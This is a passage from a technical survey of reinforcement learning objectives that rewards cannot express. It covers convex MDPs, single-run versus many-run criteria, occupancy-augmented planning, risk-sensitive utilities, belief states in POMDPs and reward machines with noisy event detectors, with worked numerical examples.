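Some objectives can be maximised only by choosing at random. Lepel and Barakat study cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and overweight rare events. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person treats a probability p as √p and values gains in proportion to their size. A sure gain of 1 then scores 1, and a gamble that gives 2 with probability ¼ scores 2 × √¼, which is also 1. If a fair coin flip decides between them, the gain is at least 1 with probability 0.625 and reaches 2 with probability 0.125. The coin flip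 therefore scores √0.625 + √0.125, or about 1.14, which is more than either option scores alone.

Lepel and Barakat search for good policies by following the gradient of the objective. Their algorithm converges to policies that no small change improves to first order, but these may not be the best policies.

### Rewards that change during learning

The direction in which an objective fails the coin-flip test suggests how to optimise it. Under CVaR or a variance penalty, a coin flip between two policies never scores more than the average of their scores, so the score is convex in the trajectory distribution. A convex score is the maximum of a family of linear scores, each of which corresponds to a reward. Since the designer and the agent are both maximising, they can search for one good reward, as they did with the family of targets for CVaR.

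The smallest average and the entropy of the occupancy are both concave, which means that choosing between two policies by coin flip never scores less than the average of their scores. A concave score is the minimum of a family of linear scores, each of which corresponds to a reward. The agent therefore has to do well under whichever reward gives its policy the lowest score, and that reward changes with the policy. Researchers call such problems convex MDPs because maximising a concave score is the same as minimising a convex loss.

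One solution is to keep changing the reward. In each round, the designer takes the derivative of the objective with respect to the time spent in each state-action pair and uses it as the reward. The agent finds a good policy for this reward, and the designer mixes that policy with the earlier ones. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a gradient formula based on the same principle, which has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with the derivative in place of the reward.

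For entropy, the derivative gives a reward of −log d, up to a constant, for a place where the agent spends a share d of its time. Suppose it spends 90% of its time on the left and 10% on the right. The reward is then 0.11 on the left and 2.30 on the right, so the best policy for this reward is to stay on the right. Giving this policy a quarter of the weight in the mixture changes the shares to 67.5% and 32.5%, and the rewards to 0.39 and 1.12. Another round brings the shares to 50.6% and 49.4%. At the same weight, the next round would overshoot to 38% and 62%, so the weight of each new policy has to shrink over time.

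At an even split, both places give the same reward, so every policy is optimal for the final reward, including one that always stays on the left. Optimizing the final reward therefore doesn't make an agent divide its time evenly. The solution is the mixture the agent built up over all the rounds.

Constraints on average costs fit the same scheme. Liu and colleagues write them as a game in which the agent minimises a weighted sum of costs and an opponent chooses the weights. The game is equivalent to the original problem if some policy stays strictly within every limit and the opponent can choose the right weights. These weights are the same kind of multiplier as those added to the state in an earlier section.

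In a small, known environment, the designer can optimise directly over occupancies and find the global optimum of a convex MDP. With a neural network, finding the global optimum is no longer guaranteed, because the occupancy depends on the network's parameters in a complicated way. Liu and colleagues prove convergence only to points where the gradient is close to zero.

### An objective that passes the coin-flip test but has no reward

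Suppose a policy scores 1 if its return is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If two policies both score 1, so does a coin flip between them. If both score 0, the coin flip also has some chance of a negative return, so it scores 0.

This objective is still not an expected utility. A coin flip between a policy that scores 1 and one that scores 0 always scores 0, even if it picks the bad policy only once in a million runs. Under a reward, the coin flip would have to rank strictly between the two. Failing the coin-flip test therefore proves that an objective has no reward, but passing it does not prove that one exists.

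Ávila Pires and colleagues show that distributional dynamic programming can optimise this objective with a stock, in undiscounted runs of bounded length. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run and keeps the full distribution of returns for each state and stock, so it can check for any chance of a negative total. The algorithm only works if the objective is "indifferent to mixtures", meaning that if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it is also at least as good when the start is random. The certainty objective meets this condition, but CVaR and the distance to a target distribution in general do not.

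If some policy is certain to avoid a negative total, such a policy can also be found by maximizing an ordinary reward, such as −1 for each run with a negative total. But this reward ranks a policy with a 1% risk of a negative total above one with a 50% risk, while the objective treats the two as equally bad.

For endless discounted runs, the known guarantees for distributional dynamic programming also require the objective to be Lipschitz, so that a small change in the return distribution has a limited effect on the score. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that every Lipschitz objective that is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. They leave open whether the algorithm needs the Lipschitz condition.

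### A whole distribution as the state

In *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) recover dynamic programming by redefining the state. Their example is an investor who cares about the mean and variance of final wealth. They replace the investor's current wealth with the probability distribution of wealth across all possible runs. An action becomes a rule that assigns an investment to every level of wealth.

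The new process has no randomness, because the current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution. The final score depends on the last distribution, so it can include a variance or any other function of an average. The usual backward calculation finds the best rule for every possible distribution at every step. A forward calculation from the actual starting wealth then gives the distributions that will occur and the rules to apply.

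The method finds the same investment policy as the embedding method from the earlier section on CVaR and variance, but without searching for a target. At each step, the investor puts an amount into risky assets that is proportional to a fixed amount plus the average wealth across runs, minus the investor's own wealth.

Planning with the distribution can also give a better policy than planning without it. Some economists instead treat the investor at each date as a different player, who expects later players to follow their own preferences. The investor then invests amounts that don't depend on wealth. In an example by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, this policy falls short of the best one by 1.04ᴺ − 1 − 0.04N over N periods. The shortfall is zero for one period, 0.08 for ten and 4.1 for fifty.

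In another of their examples, the objective penalizes a controller for the effort of moving a quantity and for the square of the quantity's average final value. If the quantity starts at 0 and random noise averages out, the best policy is to do nothing. Individual runs can end far from 0, but the objective depends only on the average over runs.

This new state, the distribution at step n, is the same in every run once the policy and the starting distribution are fixed, so the agent can look it up from the time step alone. It is not a memory variable in the sense of the first section, because a memory variable changes with what has happened in the current run. The agent also can't receive the final score as a reward in a single run, because the variance across runs can't be computed from one level of final wealth. The designer needs a model of the environment or many runs to estimate it. The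 linearity result still holds for ordinary runs, and the method avoids it only by treating the entire collection of runs as a single run.

The calculation can also be enormous. Xia and Yu call it intractable because the state is continuous and has many dimensions. With ten original states and probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are about 4.3 trillion distributions. With four actions per state, there are also about a million deterministic rules for each distribution. The problem becomes manageable if a few numbers are enough to describe any distribution that can occur. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of a linear system with normally distributed noise and linear rules, where the mean and variance are enough.

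## What changes when the objective is judged on a single run?

Adding memory to the state can recover a close variant of many objectives that no reward can express. The variant applies the same function f to each run before averaging, instead of averaging first.

Suppose an agent acts once, flipping a fair coin to receive the reward vector (4, 0) or (0, 4), and f is the smaller of the two totals. Each total averages 2 over many runs, so the criterion on averages, f(E[G]), is 2. But one total is 0 in every run, so the per-run criterion, E[f(G)], is 0.

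The per-run criterion gives each finished run a fixed number, so the designer can give that number as a reward at the end if the agent keeps track of its totals. The criterion on averages can't be turned into a reward with any amount of memory, because it fails the coin-flip test from the previous section. Always taking (4, 0) and always taking (0, 4) both score 0, but a coin flip between them scores 2.

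### Which criterion does the designer want?

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give two contrasting examples in *It's a matter of timescale*. A company that edits large numbers of videos every day cares about its average power use, throughput and delay, so it should average outcomes before computing their utility. A patient goes through a treatment only once, so they have little interest in the utility of the average outcome.

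Running a policy many times doesn't by itself justify judging it on its average return. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares two policies for an agent with two rewards. One policy earns 50% more of each reward on average but scores zero on every run. According to the survey, as quoted in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), this policy is preferable only if "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". A hospital may give the same treatment to thousands of patients, but one patient's good result doesn't make up for another's bad one, so the second condition fails and the per-run criterion still applies.

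According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly average over runs before judging the result, while game theorists mostly judge each run. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the per-run criterion automatically accounts for risk because it is an expected utility.

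Some problems need both criteria. Mertens and colleagues imagine a firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for a month. A high dose on one day does immediate harm, and the month's total and a high average over many months each do further harm. The daily harm is an ordinary Markov reward. Writing the monthly harm as a reward requires a running total for each worker, and no amount of memory can turn the harm from long-run averages into a reward. Mertens and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores for the three harms and searched for a policy with an evolutionary algorithm, which requires only one score for each policy.

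They also trained agents on each criterion separately. The agent trained on the per-run criterion rotated the workers so that each received close to the monthly limit of 400. The agent trained on the criterion for averages and the one trained on the combined score both gave much of the worst work to the least experienced worker.

This difference probably comes more from the learning algorithms than from the criteria. The monthly score is the sum of three numbers, one per worker, each close to 1 if the worker is far below the limit, ½ at the limit and close to 0 far above it. Keeping everyone at the limit scores about 1.5. Always giving the most toxic task to the least experienced worker scores nearly 2 in almost every run, so it is also better under the per-run criterion, and the per-run agent seems to have stopped at a local optimum.

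### The score depends on the number of runs

Objectives such as exploration and imitation depend on how an agent divides its time, so f takes the occupancy as its input. Researchers call a decision process with such an objective a general-utility MDP. With discounting, the occupancy of a single run is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × (the sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the agent takes a in s).

The standard objective applies f to the average of d over all runs. A designer who will see only K runs should instead average d over those K runs, apply f, and take the expected value of the result. Setting K = 1 gives the per-run criterion, and as K grows the score approaches the standard objective.

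The table shows this for an agent that flips a fair coin in each run. The middle column continues the example with (4, 0) and (0, 4). The last column gives the entropy, in bits, of a choice between left and right.

| Runs judged together | Smaller average total | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| unlimited | 2 | 1 |

The best policy can change too. Suppose the agent could also choose an option that always returns (1, 1), which scores 1 for any number of runs. This option beats the coin flip if the designer judges one run, ties with it for two or three, and loses to it for four or more.

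Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much an agent loses if it optimises for unlimited runs when only n runs count. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n),

where S is the number of states, T is the length of a run and L limits how steeply f can change. Four times as many runs halve this bound. The loss matters most when n is small, as when engineers train a robot in a simulator and then judge it on one attempt in the real world.

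In one example, an agent has six steps to spread its time evenly over three states. When the objective is judged on the average over runs, the best policy chooses at random in every state, so some of its runs are uneven. The best policy for a single run uses the record of states already visited to divide its time equally in every run, without any randomness.

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference fades away if runs never end. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is true only in some cases. With discounting, the early steps carry most of the weight however long the run is, so chance events at the start still matter. If f curves by at least a certain amount everywhere (strong convexity, with constant c), the gap between K runs and unlimited runs is at least

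(c/2K) × (the sum of the variances of the entries of d).

The gap in the entropy column follows this 1/K pattern, at about 0.08 for ten runs and 0.01 for a hundred. The gap in the smaller-total column shrinks more slowly, as 1/√K, from 0.49 to 0.16, because the minimum has a kink where the two totals are equal.

The single-run and many-run criteria can agree when the objective uses long-run averages instead of discounting. If all runs under any fixed policy end up in the same group of states and keep revisiting it, every endless run has the same occupancy, so the objective has the same value for one run as for many. When Santos and colleagues added a little noise to their test environments, so that every state could lead to every other, the gap between the criteria disappeared for long-run averages but remained under discounting.

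This agreement holds only for policies without memory. The agent from the previous section, which flips a coin once and then repeats the same action forever, has an entropy of 0 in every run, but 1 bit when the entropy is computed from frequencies averaged over runs.

### The running occupancy as memory

Mutti and colleagues turn the single-run problem into an ordinary MDP by storing the whole history and applying f at the end. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, store a running occupancy o instead, and call the result the occupancy MDP. The memory has one entry for each state-action pair, and all entries start at 0. If the agent takes a in s at step t, then

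o(s, a) increases by γᵗ.

The agent pays nothing until step H, when the run stops and it pays the cost

f((1 − γ)o / (1 − γᴴ)).

The factor in front of o makes the entries add up to 1. The agent doesn't need a clock, because it can work out the time step from the sum of the entries.

Santos and colleagues prove that this process is equivalent to the single-run problem with runs of length H. A policy on pairs (s, o) has the same average cost in both, so a policy within ε of the best in one is within ε of the best in the other. The augmentation therefore succeeds in the strongest of the three senses. The equivalence also implies that some deterministic policy on these pairs is optimal, whereas the criterion on averages often requires an agent to randomise.

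For endless runs, stopping at step H adds at most 8Lγᴴ to the loss. With γ = 0.9, H = 100 and L = 4, the value for the squared distance that Santos and colleagues use for imitation, the bound is less than 0.001. It doesn't strictly apply to entropy, whose slope is infinite at zero. They avoid this by assuming that every entry of the occupancy stays above some small positive number, but a run that never visits some state breaks the assumption. The error still tends to zero as H grows, because entropy is continuous.

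The running occupancy is easy to update, but it usually keeps as much information as the full history. Santos and colleagues state that each history has its own pair (s, o) of state and running occupancy, but their proof fails for some discount factors. If γ ≈ 0.618, then 1 = γ + γ², so in an environment with one state, taking action x once and then y twice gives the same occupancy as taking y once and then x twice. The equivalence still holds, because two histories with the same state and occupancy lead to the same future costs. For any rational γ, including the 0.9 in their experiments, each history does have its own pair.

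Discounting makes the memory so large. In an environment with one state and two actions, an agent can reach step 20 through 2²⁰ (about a million) different histories, and with γ = 0.9 each produces a different record. Without discounting, the record is a count of how often the agent took each action, and there are only 21 possible counts.

### Why the single-run problem is hard

Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a target k. No algorithm can always solve this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

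They turn the list into an environment with one state for each number. The agent visits the states in order and chooses in each whether to include the number. The cost is

f(d) = (sum of the included numbers − k)²,

with weights that cancel the discounting, so that the sum is a linear function of d. A policy with a cost of 0 exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to k. An algorithm that could always decide whether some policy stays below a given cost would therefore solve subset sum. Nothing in this environment is random and f is convex, so the difficulty comes from neither chance nor an irregular objective.

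With the numbers 4, 7, 11 and 20, the agent can reach k = 18 by including 7 and 11. No subset sums to 19, so for k = 19 every run has a positive cost. Under the criterion on averages, k = 19 is easy. If the agent includes each number with probability 19/42, the sum averages 19 and the cost is 0, although no single run sums to 19.

The proof relies on the numbers being large. In this example the agent could remember the sum so far, which is a whole number from 0 to 42. If the numbers have hundreds of digits, each number can double how many sums are possible.

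### Planning during the run

Since the occupancy MDP is too large to solve completely, Santos and colleagues plan only for the run in progress. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current state and record and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. The agent takes the action that looks best, observes the result and searches again. With unlimited simulations, this finds the best action at every step.

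In the experiments, the agent ran 4,000 search iterations before each action, with γ = 0.9. Runs lasted 100 steps in three small test environments and 200 steps in three standard ones: FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice), Taxi (collecting and delivering a passenger) and MountainCar (driving up a steep hill). The researchers compared the search with random actions and with the policy that is optimal when the objective is judged on averages. The table gives the mean cost over ten runs, and lower is better.

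| Task | Random | Optimal on averages | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, small environment | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small environment | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
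| Worst of three costs, small environment | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The search did better in eight of the nine settings and made no difference in the ninth, imitation in Taxi. When judged on single runs, the policy that is optimal for averages over many runs explored FrozenLake only slightly better than random actions did.

The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from memory. The tree search optimises a different criterion from the baseline and also uses the running occupancy, while the baseline uses only the current state. A memoryless policy trained on the per-run criterion would have separated the effect of memory from that of the criterion. The search also needs a simulator while the agent acts, and a 200-step run takes 800,000 iterations. Santos and colleagues note that the running occupancy becomes impractical in large environments because it has an entry for every state-action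 pair.

### When some runs go badly

The per-run criterion still averages over runs, so many good runs can offset a few very bad ones. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should explore three rooms evenly, where the way into the third may damage it permanently. The robot explores more evenly if it tries to enter the third room and succeeds, but alternating between the two safe rooms gives the same middling result every time.

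To let the designer choose between such policies, they replace the average with the entropic risk measure

(1/β) log E[exp(β f(d))],

which is the exponential utility from earlier sections, applied to the cost of each run. When β is close to 0 this is almost the ordinary average, and a larger β gives more weight to the worst runs. The occupancy MDP needs no further memory, because the designer can charge exp(β f(d)) at the end of each run.

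Their main exploration test used a 10×10 grid in which the agent could get stuck on difficult ground. For each β, they did 128 runs of a tree search adapted to this risk measure.

| β | Mean cost | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| 1000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The cautious agent nearly halved the worst cost by avoiding the difficult ground altogether, but its average cost was almost twice as high. In an imitation task on the same grid, the agent with the highest β stayed on safe ground for the first 40 steps and took its risks later, when discounting reduced the penalty for getting stuck. In a third test, an agent had to bring two resources home past enemies. With β = 8 it was never defeated, but in 82% of runs it brought back either nothing or only the less important resource.

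Santos and colleagues leave CVaR to future work, but their equivalence theorem already covers it, because a policy's final cost has the same distribution in both processes. For a fixed target, the designer can set the cost at the end of the run to any amount by which f(d) exceeds the target, then search over targets as in the earlier section on CVaR. A practical algorithm is still missing, since each target adds another planning problem on a state space as large as the set of histories.

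## What if the agent cannot observe what it needs to remember?

In every earlier example, the agent could observe whatever its memory had to record, such as rewards, costs or the events that move an automaton. But real sensors miss events, and some rewards only become known much later. An agent that can't be sure of its memory value can instead track the probability of each possible value. It has to track these probabilities jointly with the state, because estimating the two separately can lead to bad choices.

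### Belief states

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state. It sees an observation o, whose probability depends on the state. The agent's belief state b gives each state s the probability b(s), based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b'(s') = Pr(o | s') × Σₛ T(s' | s, a) b(s) / N,

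where N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the coming season will be wet or dry. One season in five is wet, so the initial belief in a wet season is 0.2. A forecast that is right 80% of the time then predicts a wet season. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for wet and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for dry, so the new belief is ½ for each. (The type of season doesn't change, so the transition step has no effect here.)

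The farmer now plants two fields, one after the other. Rice earns 4 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, and wheat does the reverse. The farmer sees no earnings until both fields are planted.

If the objective is the average total, the farmer needs to remember only the belief. The average reward for an action is Σₛ b(s)R(s, a), and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation. Beliefs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP. Past earnings add the same amount to the total whatever the farmer does next, so the farmer can choose well without seeing them. Here each crop earns 2 on average, so any choice is optimal.

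### Why a nonlinear utility needs a joint belief

Suppose the farmer needs a total of at least 4 to get through the winter. After planting rice in the first field, the farmer should plant wheat in the second, which guarantees a total of 4. Planting rice again gives a total of 8 or 0. After planting wheat first, the farmer should plant rice second.

The belief about the season is ½ in both cases, so it can't tell the farmer which crop to plant. A separate estimate of past earnings doesn't help either, because the first field has earned 0 or 4 with equal probability whichever crop is in it. The two cases differ only in which earnings go with which season:

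| First crop | Wet, earned 4 | Wet, earned 0 | Dry, earned 4 | Dry, earned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Wheat | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this kind of joint belief is enough in general to minimise the expected utility of the total cost. They assume bounded costs and some continuity conditions that always hold when there are finitely many states and actions. In runs of fixed length, an optimal policy needs only the time step, the observable part of the state, and the joint distribution of the hidden part and the accumulated cost. At each step, every possible total grows by the cost for its paired hidden state, and Bayes' rule then reweights the pairs.

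If the agent can work out each cost from what it observes, it needs only an ordinary belief and a running total of the costs, instead of a joint belief. *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* treats this case separately from the one where costs are hidden, for an agent that maximises its chance of staying within a cost limit.

Bäuerle and Rieder also consider a house seller who doesn't know the state of the market, which determines both the offers and the hidden cost of waiting for another one. The seller should accept any offer above a level that depends on the joint belief. The cost per offer here is fixed for each state of the market, so the belief about the market and the number of offers so far determine the joint belief.

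An agent with exponential utility needs no stock when rewards are visible and undiscounted. When they are hidden, it still needs only a distribution over hidden states, which it computes by multiplying the ordinary probability of each state by the average of e^(−past earnings) in that state and rescaling. If the farmer has this utility and has planted rice, the weights are ½e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.009 for wet and ½ for dry, or 0.018 and 0.982 after rescaling. The farmer therefore plants wheat as the second crop, as if a dry season were almost certain. The forecast hasn't changed, but a wet season matters less because the farmer would already have earned 4 in it. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) uses a similar distribution without rescaling it, so that it also keeps track of the risk-sensitive rewards.

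### When rewards disappear after training

An agent that keeps a record of its rewards still needs to receive them after training. Rewards remain available in a video game or in online trading, but they are harder to provide for a robot that learns to fold clothes or open doors. Calculating that robot's rewards may require motion capture or thermal cameras, which the designer may not want to install everywhere the robot works.

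*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* extends the earlier example, in which the utility is the smaller of two totals, to show what can go wrong. The agent first chooses a route. The risky route gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then lets the agent choose between the same two rewards. The safe route lets the agent finish with (3, 3).

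If the agent has to use a learned model's predictions in place of the true rewards, the model predicts (2, 2) for the first payment on the risky route. As before, the agent cannot tell from this average which total it needs to raise.

| Rewards in training | Rewards after training | Route | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | risky | 4 |
| true | predicted | risky | 2 |
| predicted | predicted | safe | 3 |

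The second agent has another problem. It never encountered a stock of (2, 2) in training, so its choice there may be arbitrary.

The paper's remedy is to train the reward model first and then train the agent on the model's predictions. This is easier than most reward modelling because the model can learn directly from examples of the true rewards, so the designer doesn't have to infer them from demonstrations or human preferences.

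However, training on average rewards can also mislead the agent. Suppose the risky route ends after its first reward and the alternative is a guaranteed (1, 1). The predicted reward for the risky route is (2, 2), which has a utility of 2, so an agent trained on predictions takes that route, although its true utility is always 0. Any concave utility can cause this error, because the utility of the average reward is never lower than the average utility. The designer can avoid it by using the predictions only to update the agent's memory and calculating the utility from the true rewards, which are still available in training. Alternatively, the model can predict the whole distribution of rewards, which gives the agent a joint belief like Bäuerle and Rieder's.

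The paper also suggests borrowing methods from research on "privileged information", which an agent has only during training. Some first train an expert that has this information and then derive a policy that works without it. Simply imitating the expert would fail here, because the expert takes the risky route and its imitator would score 2.

Other researchers study missing rewards with monitored MDPs, in which a separate process determines whether the agent sees its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the task stays the same if a human supervisor who gives the rewards leaves. But if the agent can never see any rewards, even in training, any policy could be optimal, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such problems "hopeless".

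In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but doing so reduces its total reward. The agent has to press the button to learn the task, but the best policy never presses it. With a nonlinear utility, seeing the rewards can be worth this loss even after learning. If the agent gives up c units of each reward to see the first payment on the original risky route, it can finish with (4 − c, 4 − c), which is better than the safe route whenever c is below 1.

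### When the agent is unsure which events happened

A reward machine's memory state depends on events such as "coffee collected". If the detector for these events can err, the agent can't be sure of the memory state. Even an accurate detector leaves a lot of doubt about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that the cell really has coffee is only

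0.99 × 2 / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that an agent with an unreliable detector faces a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a memory state. The choice of detector doesn't change the best achievable value, because its output is a function of observations the agent already has. But a good detector can make learning much easier. Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate u:

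- Trust the detector. The agent assumes that the detector's best guess is correct and updates the machine as usual.
- Update independently. The agent carries a probability for each memory state and updates these with the detector's probabilities, as if the detector's errors at different steps were unrelated.
- Predict from the history. A neural network estimates the probabilities of the memory states directly from the whole history.

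They illustrate the difference with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that has gold with probability 0.3. If it treats each dig as independent, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.51 after a second dig in the same cell and to 0.97 after ten. The correct belief stays at 0.3, because either every dig there yields gold or none does.

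The table shows what agents learned to do in three of the four test tasks.

| Task | Trust the detector | Update independently | Predict from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring gold to the depot | digs up pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | often reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
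| Finish the chores in a kitchen | finishes them | stays outside | finishes them |

The driving agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The chance of a red light is usually below ½, so an agent that trusts the detector concludes that it hasn't broken the rule. In the kitchen task, each chore is already done at the start with probability ⅓, but the agent can't check from outside. If it treats each step's update as independent, its belief that a given chore has been done rises to 0.98 after ten steps, so it has no reason to go in. The agent that trusts the detector assumes that no chore is done, so it succeeds partly by luck.

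In the fourth task, a robot had to touch a pillar of a named colour. All three methods worked, probably because the robot could remove any doubt about whether it had reached a pillar by moving closer.

Predicting from the history did about as well as seeing the true events in all four tasks. Agents that remembered their observations but didn't use the reward machine made little progress. Li and colleagues prove that, of the three methods, only prediction from the history can give the correct belief in every partially observable environment. One reason is that later evidence can change what the agent should believe about the past. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance it ran a red light and then learns the light was green. Its belief should fall to zero, but independent updates can't lower it if the machine has no transition out of "ran a red light".

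The drawback is that the predictor needs labelled training data. In the three tasks with neural networks, Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 runs labelled with the true memory states, and all their agents received the true rewards during training. Labels for rare events may be hard to get. The other two methods can use a general-purpose detector. In the driving task, the language model GPT-4o worked nearly as well as a detector trained for the purpose.

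Parac and colleagues use independent updates and don't need the true events during training. Their agents also learn the reward machine itself, which a later section covers. In the main tests, only the detector for the first required event (or, in one task, the first two) was noisy, and a detection was correct with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The agents usually did about as well as agents with a correct, hand-written machine, whereas a method that treated every detection as correct did much worse under noise. When detections were correct with probability 0.8, agents learned to visit three places in order, but performance began to fall with four places and dropped sharply with five.

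They also tested a simple threshold, which counts an event only if its probability is high enough. With detections that were 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked, but one of 0.9 rejected every event and the agents couldn't learn the task.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that independent updates can overestimate the belief. In the coffee example, three detections in the same cell give beliefs of 0.65, 0.88 and 0.96, although the agent hasn't moved. The researchers saw little effect on performance, but the update is wrong whatever causes the sensor's errors. If the sensor always makes the same error in a given cell, the belief should stay at 0.65. If each reading has a separate 1% chance of error, two detections justify a belief of 0.995, while a detection followed by a non-detection should bring it back to about 0.02. Independent updates leave it at 0.65.

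To get this right, the agent needs a joint belief about whether the cell has coffee and which state the machine is in. The agent in *RLAF* (2025) instead keeps a belief about the hidden part of the environment and a separate confidence level for the automaton's state. This takes less memory but, as with the farmer's season and earnings, it can't record how the two are related.

### Augmentation can reveal too much

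If the designer adds memory to a partially observable environment and lets the agent see it, the agent may learn something it couldn't have known. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, León and Malvone, 2022) studies POMDPs whose rewards depend on the history of hidden states. In the paper's example, a run starts in s1 with probability 0.3 or in s2 with probability 0.7, and the two look the same to the agent. The agent then passes through s3 and chooses whether to finish in s1 or s2. It gets a reward of 1 if it finishes in the state it didn't start in.

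The best policy is to finish in s1, which succeeds in 70% of runs. If the designer adds the starting state to the memory and shows it to the agent, the agent can succeed every time. But the agent could not follow that policy in the original environment, even though the augmented process has the same transitions and gives the same reward for every run. Matching transitions and rewards would be enough if the agent could see everything. Li and colleagues' construction avoids this problem because the observation depends only on the environment state, so the memory state stays hidden.

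Belardinelli and colleagues rule out such leaks by also requiring the two processes to give the same reward for corresponding sequences of beliefs. However, their formula for this reward multiplies the beliefs at different steps as if the hidden states at those steps were independent. Suppose the hidden state is s1 or s2 with equal probability and never changes, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it finishes in a different state from the one it started in. The average reward should be 0, but the formula gives ½. A joint belief about the starting and current states gives the correct value.

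### What it costs to carry a belief

A belief is a list of continuous probabilities, so even a small POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs. With ten environment states and three automaton states, a joint belief contains 29 independent numbers. Replacing the automaton with a stock that has 100 possible values raises this to 999. Only some beliefs can occur from a given start, but their number grows quickly. With four actions and two possible observations, ten steps can lead to up to 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, different beliefs.

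Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, even for an ordinary sum of rewards over a limited number of steps. Bayes' rule also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. The agent often has to approximate its belief, for example with a neural network that reads the history.

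## What does the larger state space cost in computation and data?

Adding memory multiplies the number of states by the number of memory values, and the computation needed for planning grows roughly in proportion. The data needed for learning doesn't grow as much, because the designer already knows how the memory changes and the agent only has to learn how the original environment behaves.

### Counting the pairs

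Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, runs last 100 steps, and every reward is a whole number from −10 to 10. The total lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so there are 2,001 possible totals and about two million combinations of state and total. If the best action also depends on the time step, there are about 99 million possible combinations, which is still manageable. If the agent has to track two such totals, there are about four billion combinations even without the time step.

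These counts are low because the rewards are whole numbers, so many different histories have the same total. If the 21 possible rewards are arbitrary real numbers, two histories may have the same total only when they contain each reward equally often. There can then be up to 2.9 × 10²² different totals after 100 steps. Discounting also increases the number of possible totals because it makes the order of rewards matter, as it did for the running occupancy in an earlier section.

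An automaton can also be very large even if the instruction is short. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton for an LTL formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Suppose a robot reads a series of codes, each with n binary digits, and must finish by repeating one of them. The automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ codes have appeared, so it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is about 4.3 billion for five digits. The formula's length grows only as n². Many instructions need far fewer states. The coffee task, for example, needed only two memory states.

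### How much memory a limit on variance requires

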